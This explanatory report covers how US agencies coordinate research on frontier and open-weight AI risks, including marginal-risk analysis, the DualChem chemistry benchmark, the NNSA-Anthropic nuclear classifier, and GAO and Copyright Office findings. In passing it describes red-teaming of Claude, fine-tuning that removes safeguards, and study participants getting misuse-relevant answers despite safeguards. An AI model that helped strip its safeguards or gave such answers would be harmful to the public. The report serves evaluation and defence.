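# How government agencies coordinate research on frontier AI risks and open models

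## Why do several agencies need to study the same AI models?

Governments study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn what the models can do and what harm or benefit may come from their use. In the United States, many offices do this work. Some are sector agencies, which specialize in one field, such as energy, health or copyright. Others test models or coordinate policy across fields. They study the same models because a single model affects all their fields, and each office's staff can judge only part of what it produces.

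Suppose a user asks one model for instructions to synthesise a toxic compound, a plan to break into a company's network, and a chapter in the style of a living novelist. A chemist can tell whether the synthesis would work and whether the steps are already in a textbook, but judging whether the attack would succeed against a well-maintained network takes a security specialist. Neither can settle whether the developer had the right to train the model on the novelist's books, which is a legal question.

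### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples, so that they encode what the model has learned without anyone writing them by hand.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they see only the model's responses. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A developer may also choose an arrangement in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, widening access in stages so that problems have time to appear, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences can be hard to enforce.

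*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the fullest official American account of the effects of publishing a model's weights. It comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) with far less money and skill than it takes to train one from scratch. A hospital can adapt a model to its needs and run it on its own machines, so that patients' data never leave the building. But a hostile user can also train away the developer's safeguards and share the altered copy. Users get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer can screen what they send in, whereas it cannot see or screen what people do with a copy on their own computers.

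The developer also cannot take the weights back. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the file still has it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. If an agency finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can still change the model or limit access to it. The same finding about an open-weight model may come too late to do more than help people prepare. For this reason, NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

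Published weights have also created an open ecosystem of developers, hosts, researchers and users who build on open-weight models, along with their shared tools and data. NTIA credited open models with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research, reducing a few large companies' control of the market, and letting people use AI without giving their data to a third party. Academics and non-profits that don't have their own models can also do safety research on open ones. An agency that studied only the dangers of open models could not weigh them against the benefits that a restriction would take away.

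### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over open-weight models is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and closed models. If a model repeats instructions that anyone could find with a search engine, its marginal risk may be close to zero even if the instructions are dangerous.

NTIA counted a risk from published weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from search engines and other non-AI technologies, from less capable AI models, and from weights already in circulation. It also warned against using this test to justify releasing an unsafe model just because another one exists.

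NTIA had to assess "dual-use foundation models", a legal category for general models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. The size threshold soon became outdated. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to qualify, outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The term "frontier AI" avoids this problem because it is relative, but it therefore has no fixed boundary.

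Marginal risk is also the best reason to involve several agencies, because each comparison needs a baseline and different professions know different baselines. For chemical and biological weapons, NTIA observed that design information may not be the highest barrier, since someone still has to get the materials and equipment and make the weapon. A person who has worked in a laboratory with such materials knows where amateurs fail. In network security, the baseline includes free attack tools that anyone can download, such as Metasploit, and NTIA thought the added risk probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. In copyright, the baseline is the fair use doctrine, which permits some uses of protected works without the owner's permission. Machine learning specialists could establish that a model's answer is correct without knowing whether it adds to the existing risk.

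### What NTIA proposed in 2024

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about models with widely available weights, then report to him on their benefits and risks, with recommendations. NTIA carried out the task. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report in July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks passed certain thresholds.

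As part of collecting evidence, NTIA proposed that research and data gathering should, "where appropriate", involve collaboration between the relevant agencies. It wrote that agencies working in their own fields could give better insight into "gaps that may need to be filled to promote an open ecosystem" while dealing with the risks. For example, the US Copyright Office was examining the copyright questions that AI raises, and its findings could clarify how fair use applies to training on protected works. The Department of Energy planned to use its supercomputers to study dual-use models and their risks under its Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative.

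NTIA's wording is loose. The insight "could" come, the collaboration should happen "where appropriate", and NTIA did not say in this passage who would convene the agencies, who would pay or when the work was due. Later NTIA was a little firmer and asked for "particular care" to keep agencies working together, reasoning that the effects of these models "do not fit neatly in any one category". An appendix with a worked example about weapons adds that several agencies already monitor AI risks in their own domains, and that other agencies should defer to them there.

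Agencies can collaborate and still defer to the expert when a risk clearly belongs to one of them, but many risks do not. If a model proved good at attacking the control systems of power stations, both the Department of Energy and the government's cybersecurity agency could claim expertise, and a rule of deferring to the expert would not determine which of them to follow.

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden order that had directed NTIA to write its report. In a December 2025 order, the White House described the rescinded policy as Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The report's advice had never been binding. Agencies still needed outside expertise, and when the new administration remade the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in 2025, it told the centre to coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and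 the White House science office.

### The main American bodies

NTIA's two examples were a copyright office and an energy department. The bodies that matter most for research on frontier models now include these:

- CAISI, the testing centre just mentioned, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on national security testing.
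- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, with their nuclear scientists and supercomputers, which also serve the programme that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced for AI in science.
- The Department of Homeland Security deals with threats inside the country. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power and water to defend their networks.
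- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) conduct and fund biomedical research.
- The Treasury is responsible for financial policy and follows threats to the financial system.
- In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science, and the National Cyber Director coordinates policy on cybersecurity.

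Since October 2026, a Super Intelligence Force has also coordinated the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Treasury Secretary is also a member, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

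CAISI has the broadest testing role of these bodies but very little money. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It can hardly keep its own nuclear physicists, virologists and bank examiners on that budget, so it has to borrow them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models the public had not yet seen, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Demand for these specialists is likely to grow under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, through which the government asks for about a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive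 order* (2026).

### Changes of name

CAISI appears in official documents under three names. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

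The latest name change barely affected the centre's duties. The tasks on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists include tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the same partner agencies. The page also links to a "CAISI" assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI is a convenient name for the centre in every period because it was the official name for most of 2025 and 2026.

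Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that brought the term "Super Intelligence" into federal usage. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

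Trump's order told federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explained that SI covers exactly what the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a separate definition. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, which probably includes spam filters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted confusion because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses humans at every kind of mental task.

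In practice, a federal page about "SI" is about AI in the ordinary sense. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, calls itself a major funder of "SI research" on its *Super Intelligence* page. But some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

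The practical questions in NTIA's proposal remain under any of these names: how an agency that knows one field finds out what AI research is missing there, who organises the work on questions that cross several fields, and how the results reach the people who make policy on open-weight and closed models.

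## How can an agency's expertise reveal what AI research is missing?

An agency can look for missing research by building a full argument about one threat in its field and seeing which parts it cannot support. It names the threat, sets out what people can already do without the AI model, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model lets them do more, and records what nobody knows. The same procedure works for beneficial uses. A health agency that hopes a model will speed up diagnosis needs to know how quickly and accurately doctors already diagnose patients in order to tell whether the model helps.

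### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. They adapted them from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. An analyst who follows the steps has to:

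1. Name the threat, including how the misuse would happen, who would carry it out and what resources they would have. A lone hacker works differently from a government's hacking unit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, whether technical (spam filters) or legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or with closed models.
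5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Attackers were doing this long before language models, using fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They also have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, put up several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report bugs. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on such models.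 A closed model might not be much safer, because its developer would have to distinguish a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester doing the same thing.

In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk of people using open models to find software flaws as low. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A cybersecurity agency would have to check the rating and its assumptions again for the models of 2026. The rating does not cover writing malware, a different threat that needs its own analysis, although researchers often lump the two together.

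The same steps led to the opposite answer for fake sexual images of real people, where Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But someone can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and share it with others, who need little skill and only a laptop or phone to use it. Kapoor and colleagues found documented cases of harm and few good defences. Platforms can take down images and act against models adapted for this purpose, but nobody can recall the models already in circulation.

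They also used the framework to review seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse: targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images, and child sexual abuse material. The analysis was incomplete in six of the seven. That did not make them wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open-weight models had increased the risk to society. Researchers who seemed to disagree had often covered different steps under different assumptions, which helped explain why the debate had been so heated. Seven studies are a small sample, though, so the result may not hold for the whole literature.

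Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that analysts cannot use the framework to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, or to assess a risk nobody has thought of. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a later guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, advises evaluators to identify the attacker's bottleneck. They then estimate how far the model weakens it and how that changes the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or need for expertise. Finding the bottleneck requires someone who knows the work involved in the attack.

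### Missing baselines and weak tests

This kind of analysis exposes several kinds of gaps. Sometimes nobody has measured what people can do without the model, or the available test measures the wrong thing. Sometimes the facts exist but are secret. In other cases, nobody has tested a proposed safeguard, or nobody is sure what the law allows.

In biology, the main difficulty has been the baseline, meaning what people can do with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with a control group who had only the internet, on computer-based biology tasks that took up to 13 hours. The novices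 with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where that comparison was possible.

Better models probably explain much of the change since 2024, though the earlier work measured access to information and the later work measured accuracy on tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. None of the tasks involved handling a living organism, so they don't show how far success at a computer carries over to a laboratory. A health or defence agency with its own laboratories is better placed than a software company to find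 out.

A poor test can be worse than no test because people rely on its results. According to *SciHazard* (2026), which presents a new benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) across 12 scientific disciplines, earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether a model could recall hazardous facts, often through multiple-choice questions. They did not check whether it could help someone carry out a realistic misuse. Many also use automated graders, which lack subject expertise and tend to judge an answer by its wording, so they may rate a confident but useless answer as dangerous. Researchers promoting a new benchmark have reason to stress the faults of old ones, but a chemist can easily check this criticism by reading the answers and seeing whether the grades make sense.

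In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the newsletter writer osint4cbrne argued that AI companies and evaluators had measured biological risk and assumed that chemical risk was similar enough not to need separate tests. They started with biology because it seemed more urgent, and tests for chemical risk fell far behind.

CAISI helped fill this gap with DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the work on 28 October 2026. CAISI and Scale had been partners since February 2025 under an agreement that lets government and business do joint research. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

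DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Unlike the openly harmful requests in older benchmarks, these realistic questions could serve a good or bad purpose, because the same process can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale kept the questions private because training models on them would inflate the scores.

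Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more freely when the risk was low and the benefit high, but she found no such pattern.

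This last result gives developers a specific problem to fix, since a model can recognise a risky question and still fail to respond accordingly. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Sehwag wanted to learn how much a novice gains from a model, but a score of 67% does not measure that without a control group like the one Zhang and colleagues used. Scale also supplied all the figures, and outsiders cannot check them because the questions are private. For open-weight models, accuracy matters more than refusals, because a user can train the model to stop refusing while keeping its knowledge of chemistry.

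### Knowledge behind classification

Knowledge about nuclear weapons is the clearest example of expertise that most researchers cannot use. The people who know which questions to an AI model should cause alarm work mostly at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and they can't simply publish a list. A company that guesses what is on the list may block a student's reactor physics homework question and miss a dangerous one.

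NNSA worked around this problem with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

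Testing the classifier was also difficult because NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

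In this test the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These are Anthropic's own figures. They imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, because the 3.8% of labels that were wrong all came from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave roughly 80 benign ones. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

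Even a small false-alarm rate matters a lot on a live service, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is innocent. If 10,000 people ask and five mean harm, the classifier would probably catch all five, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100 innocent people.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gives it more context. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing that it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than the results on artificial prompts, though a spy who wasn't trying to sound suspicious would be harder to catch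 than these testers.

NNSA shared its judgement about which conversations are worrying without revealing the classified information behind it. Other agencies with classified knowledge could do the same. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could copy it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could also run such a classifier, but it would not cover copies of the model that people run privately.

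### Untested safeguards and unclear law

The Department of Homeland Security made a broader attempt to list what was missing. Biden's 2023 order required the department to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. According to MeriTalk, the office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on 21 June. The office had consulted weapons and AI experts, the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators.

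One of the office's main findings was that the risk was higher because AI companies took varied approaches and had "inconsistent access" to people who understood chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". The office proposed threat training for people who test models, provided they passed background checks or held security clearances.

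Several of the office's recommendations were for safeguards that nobody had yet defined or tested. It recommended criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases that developers might use to train models. A test of this idea would have to measure how much capability a model loses without the data, whether a user could restore that capability by fine-tuning, and how much legitimate research would suffer. The office also recommended standard sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve.

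The office also recommended more oversight of access to "cloud labs", which carry out experiments for remote customers. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) explained that getting access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for attackers, but that cloud labs might weaken it. The recommendation follows the bottleneck reasoning that CSIS recommends, and the resulting safeguard does not depend on the model. If the physical work is what stops most attackers, checking who orders experiments protects against users of both open-weight and closed models.

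The office also found that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development. Because the work was spread across agencies, they had trouble sharing information and regulating. They also lacked common guidance on which findings about AI and weapons to classify, so one agency might publish findings that another would classify. The office suggested that existing law on the life sciences, intellectual property, exports and foreign investment could fill part of the gap. It also called for "safe harbor" reporting, which generally protects people from punishment when they report a problem in good faith. Other fields have similar legal uncertainty, including the copyright questions that the Copyright Office has studied.

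The document was a useful list of open questions, but none of its recommendations was binding. Homeland Security told Nextgov that the office would pursue them through existing coordination groups. The statements Nextgov quoted about the danger were cautious, describing what AI "could" or "may" do. An agency can correctly identify missing research without having measured how much it matters.

### What an agency can and cannot do alone

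These cases illustrate what only a sector agency can contribute. NNSA has classified knowledge of threats, and the Department of Energy has laboratories where staff can check whether an AI model's dangerous answer would work. Some agencies receive reports of real incidents, and Homeland Security's weapons office wanted AI included in the threat information that federal agencies regularly exchange with states and cities. Some agencies also have legal powers that university researchers lack, such as the power to inspect a facility or demand records.

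Agencies are weaker on the AI side. An agency can't study a closed model in depth unless the developer gives it access, as Anthropic did for NNSA, and it usually has too few machine-learning staff to build good tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that in the DualChem partnership his company could build evaluations, while the government knew the risks and could bring people together. An agency with one mission also has trouble judging questions that span several fields. A chemical weapons specialist can judge what an attacker gains from a model, but has no special insight into what drug developers would lose if the government restricted it. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce exists partly to let agencies pool their expertise and equipment, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

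The Department of Energy was the agency best able to work without outside help because it had its own supercomputers. Under FASST, the plan NTIA cited as an example, it intended to use them to build AI models for science, energy and national security. It also wanted to understand how models work and how to tell whether one is trustworthy, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). A laboratory that trains its own model can change the data or the model's size and observe the effect, and the department was unusually well placed to do this with classified data.

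*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Department of Energy on 16 July 2024, lists 17 national laboratories and 40,000 scientists among the department's resources. Six days earlier, two senators had introduced a bill to support the plan. Utility Dive reported that the bill would provide $2.4 billion a year for five years and called for a programme to evaluate and reduce AI's security risks.

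FASST was unfunded in late 2024, according to Lockwood, a commentator who tracks the department's computing projects on a personal website. Lockwood later wrote that the Genesis Mission had replaced it after Biden left office. Trump created Genesis by executive order in November 2025, and it spans all 17 laboratories and NNSA, according to Department of Energy slides (2026).

More than 15 federal agencies helped draw up the Genesis mission's list of challenges, so in that respect Genesis is closer to NTIA's idea than FASST was. But the Department of Energy describes the challenges as problems where AI can change the speed and nature of scientific questions, so the agencies were mainly naming uses for AI. FASST would also have studied the models themselves. Without that work, there is a gap in research on how models behave as they grow, because such research needs large computers that few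 institutions outside the AI companies have.

### Does expertise find the right gaps?

The NNSA classifier is the best evidence that agency expertise finds gaps others would miss. Anthropic could have built a classifier alone, but it had no reliable way to know which nuclear questions were worrying. DualChem is weaker evidence because, although the government chose the field, a newsletter writer could see from public information that chemistry was behind.

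Outsiders have also found important gaps without an agency's help. Kapoor and colleagues, who worked at universities, companies and non-profit organisations, showed how incomplete the misuse studies were. Scale's research arm published the study that measured what novices gain from language models. In fields where little is secret, a sector agency's main advantage may be that it can get someone to fill a gap, rather than that it notices the gap.

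Expertise can also narrow what an agency looks for. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two threats and found considerable marginal risk in only one, fake sexual imagery. When CAISI launched the TRAINS Taskforce later that year, the domains it named were nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list was reasonable for national security agencies, and CAISI left it open to additions. But a government that relied on those agencies alone could have spent years measuring uncertain dangers while a documented one fell outside all of their missions. The early neglect of chemical tests suggests that the same can happen between neighbouring fields.

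Coordination can also fall short within a single department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2018 that Homeland Security had not fully integrated and coordinated its chemical defence programmes. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) recorded progress but still called for improvements at the office that wrote the AI report.

Financial interests can also bias judgments about what research is missing. An agency that owns supercomputers is likely to see a need for research on supercomputers, and a company that sells tests will conclude that the government needs more of them. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other domains. Lockwood claimed that the Energy Department had relabelled $320 million as Genesis funding, although some of the programmes were older than the mission.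 If that is right, agencies can also describe a gap to fit work they are already doing.

A gap may still be real. The Energy Department did have machines that few others could match. A sceptical official can check a proposal by asking which of the six steps the research would fill. A request for a supercomputer to study "AI risk" fails that check. A proposal would pass if, for example, it planned to train a series of models with and without certain data to see whether leaving the data out reduces a specific capability. A specialist from another agency could review that plan.

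Delays in recognizing new risks are harder to correct, because experts learn mostly from threats that have already appeared. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting open weights might emerge only after developers had built or released models with dangerous capabilities.

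## What have infrastructure, copyright and competition agencies found?

The broadest test of whether sector agencies can identify AI risks began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) then compared their work with a fixed list of criteria. The agencies did quite well at describing how their sectors used AI, but hardly any estimated how likely the dangers were.

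Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one lead agency, known as a sector risk management agency, which works with the companies that own the plants and networks. The nine lead agencies are seven cabinet departments, including Energy and the Treasury, plus the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration. The order gave them 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to send their assessments to Homeland Security, and required new ones every year. They sent 17, one for each sector and one for elections.

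### What GAO checked

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) evaluated risk assessments against six criteria drawn from existing federal guidance. Experts inside and outside GAO validated the criteria. An assessment fully met a criterion if it covered every element and partly met it if it covered at least one.

| What an assessment needed | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| A documented method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
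| The sector's uses of AI | 17 fully |
| The potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| The level of risk, combining likelihood and impact | None fully |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Which risk each remedy addresses | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most agencies described threats, vulnerabilities and potential harm. Only one assessment covered likelihood, which GAO defined as the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability. Without estimates of likelihood, an agency can't rank its risks. Suppose one kind of attack would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, while another would cost $10 million and has a 1 in 5 chance. The expected annual losses are $1 million and $2 million, so the second deserves more attention, but an agency that considered only the size of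 the harm would rank the first higher.

Agencies failed to match remedies to risks partly because they had not estimated how large the risks were, which left them little basis for assigning remedies. Vagueness also contributed. One agency discussed the risks of using AI to configure and run networks, and wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable, but did not say what they were.

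GAO measured whether the assessments were complete, not whether they were correct. An agency could have met all six criteria and still missed the most serious threat in its sector. GAO also withheld the sectors' names because the material might be sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the Energy Department did better than the Department of Agriculture.

The assessments were more useful as an inventory. Homeland Security counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in them. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, compared the sectors and found that operators had mostly adopted AI for functions that were already partly automated. The agencies also consistently expected attackers to use AI to improve existing cyberattack methods. Homeland Security drew on CISA's comparison for the safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners in April 2024.

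### Why the assessments fell short

The agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline was a serious constraint. CISA sent them the official template in December 2023, which left them at most about eight weeks to use it.

The template was part of the problem. It left out likelihood, level of risk and matching remedies to risks, the elements on which the agencies did worst, and most agencies said they had followed it. One office's omission therefore spread to almost every sector, a danger of central coordination that its supporters seldom mention. It is also the easiest cause to remove, since the same office can send everyone a better template.

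The lack of data is harder to fix. Most agencies struggled to find out how their sectors used AI or what had gone wrong, and CISA officials warned that historical data might remain scarce. Nobody had enough records of AI-assisted attacks on dams, for example, to estimate how likely they were. GAO's criterion still seems reasonable, because an agency could have given a rough ranking and stated its assumptions even where a precise probability would have been a guess. Others could then have seen which estimates most needed research.

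GAO did not list access to AI models among the causes, but it probably mattered. The agencies' methods included reading the literature and consulting industry. To judge whether an attacker with a model could break into a particular kind of control system, someone has to try it. In July 2024, six months after the assessments were due, NTIA still described CAISI's tests of leading models as planned. The agencies could have downloaded and tested open-weight models without a developer's permission, though they would have needed suitable staff and computers.

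Coordination can therefore remove some of these causes more easily than others. It can fix the guidance and largely solve the access problem if one testing centre obtains closed models and runs tests that the sector agencies help design. It can help with data by pooling incident reports across sectors, but it cannot supply reports that operators never made. The president set the short deadline, and sharing work may help agencies meet it, although meetings and reviews also take time. More consultation with industry would probably have helped least, because 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questionnaire said the agencies had already asked for their views on AI risk.

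CISA issued a new template in August 2024 that closed most of the gaps but did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. GAO recommended that Homeland Security quickly fix this and share the result with all nine agencies. Homeland Security agreed and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

In January 2025, the month that round was due, President Trump rescinded the order that required it. A second order, in March, led Homeland Security to pause work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviewed its policy. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and Homeland Security expected to carry it out by 31 March 2027, two years later than first promised. The department never disputed the finding, but the correction stalled because it depended on the wider policy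 under review.

### The Copyright Office on training and weights

The US Copyright Office, one of NTIA's two examples, is part of the Library of Congress. It asked for comments on AI and copyright in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. On 9 May 2025, it released *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which covers AI training. Earlier parts covered digital replicas of people and whether AI-generated works can be copyrighted.

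The Office concluded that some training on protected works would be fair use and some would not. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it someone used, and the effect on its market. The Office expected the purpose and the market effect to count most. Non-commercial research with a model that cannot reproduce parts of the works is likely to be fair. A developer probably can't rely on fair use if it copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted content that competes with those works, when licences are reasonably available. Courts will decide the many cases in between.

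The Copyright Office took a broad view of harm to the market. It said a model can reduce an author's sales by producing close copies of a book, and can also dilute the market with works in a similar style that copy no particular book. If a licence was available or feasible, that also counted against a developer who trained without one. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Office leaned towards limiting fair use claims.

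The Office described open-weight models in its technical background rather than in a section of their own. It noted there that one version of Meta's Llama 3 had more than 6 million downloads in a month. Its most important point for these models, made in a discussion of training, concerns whether the weights themselves can be an infringing copy.

The argument is that if a model produces a near-copy of a photograph the user did not supply, it must have memorised the photograph, which exists in some form in its weights. The weights are a fixed list of numbers that software can turn back into the image, much as it does with the numbers in a JPEG file. The Office therefore saw a strong argument that copying such weights, "even by parties not involved in the training process", also copies the photograph. Fair use could still excuse the copying.

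This matters more for open-weight models because every download gives someone else a copy of the weights, while a closed model's developer copies them between its own machines. On the Office's reasoning, a site that hosts the weights or a hospital that runs the model could face a copyright claim over training it had no part in.

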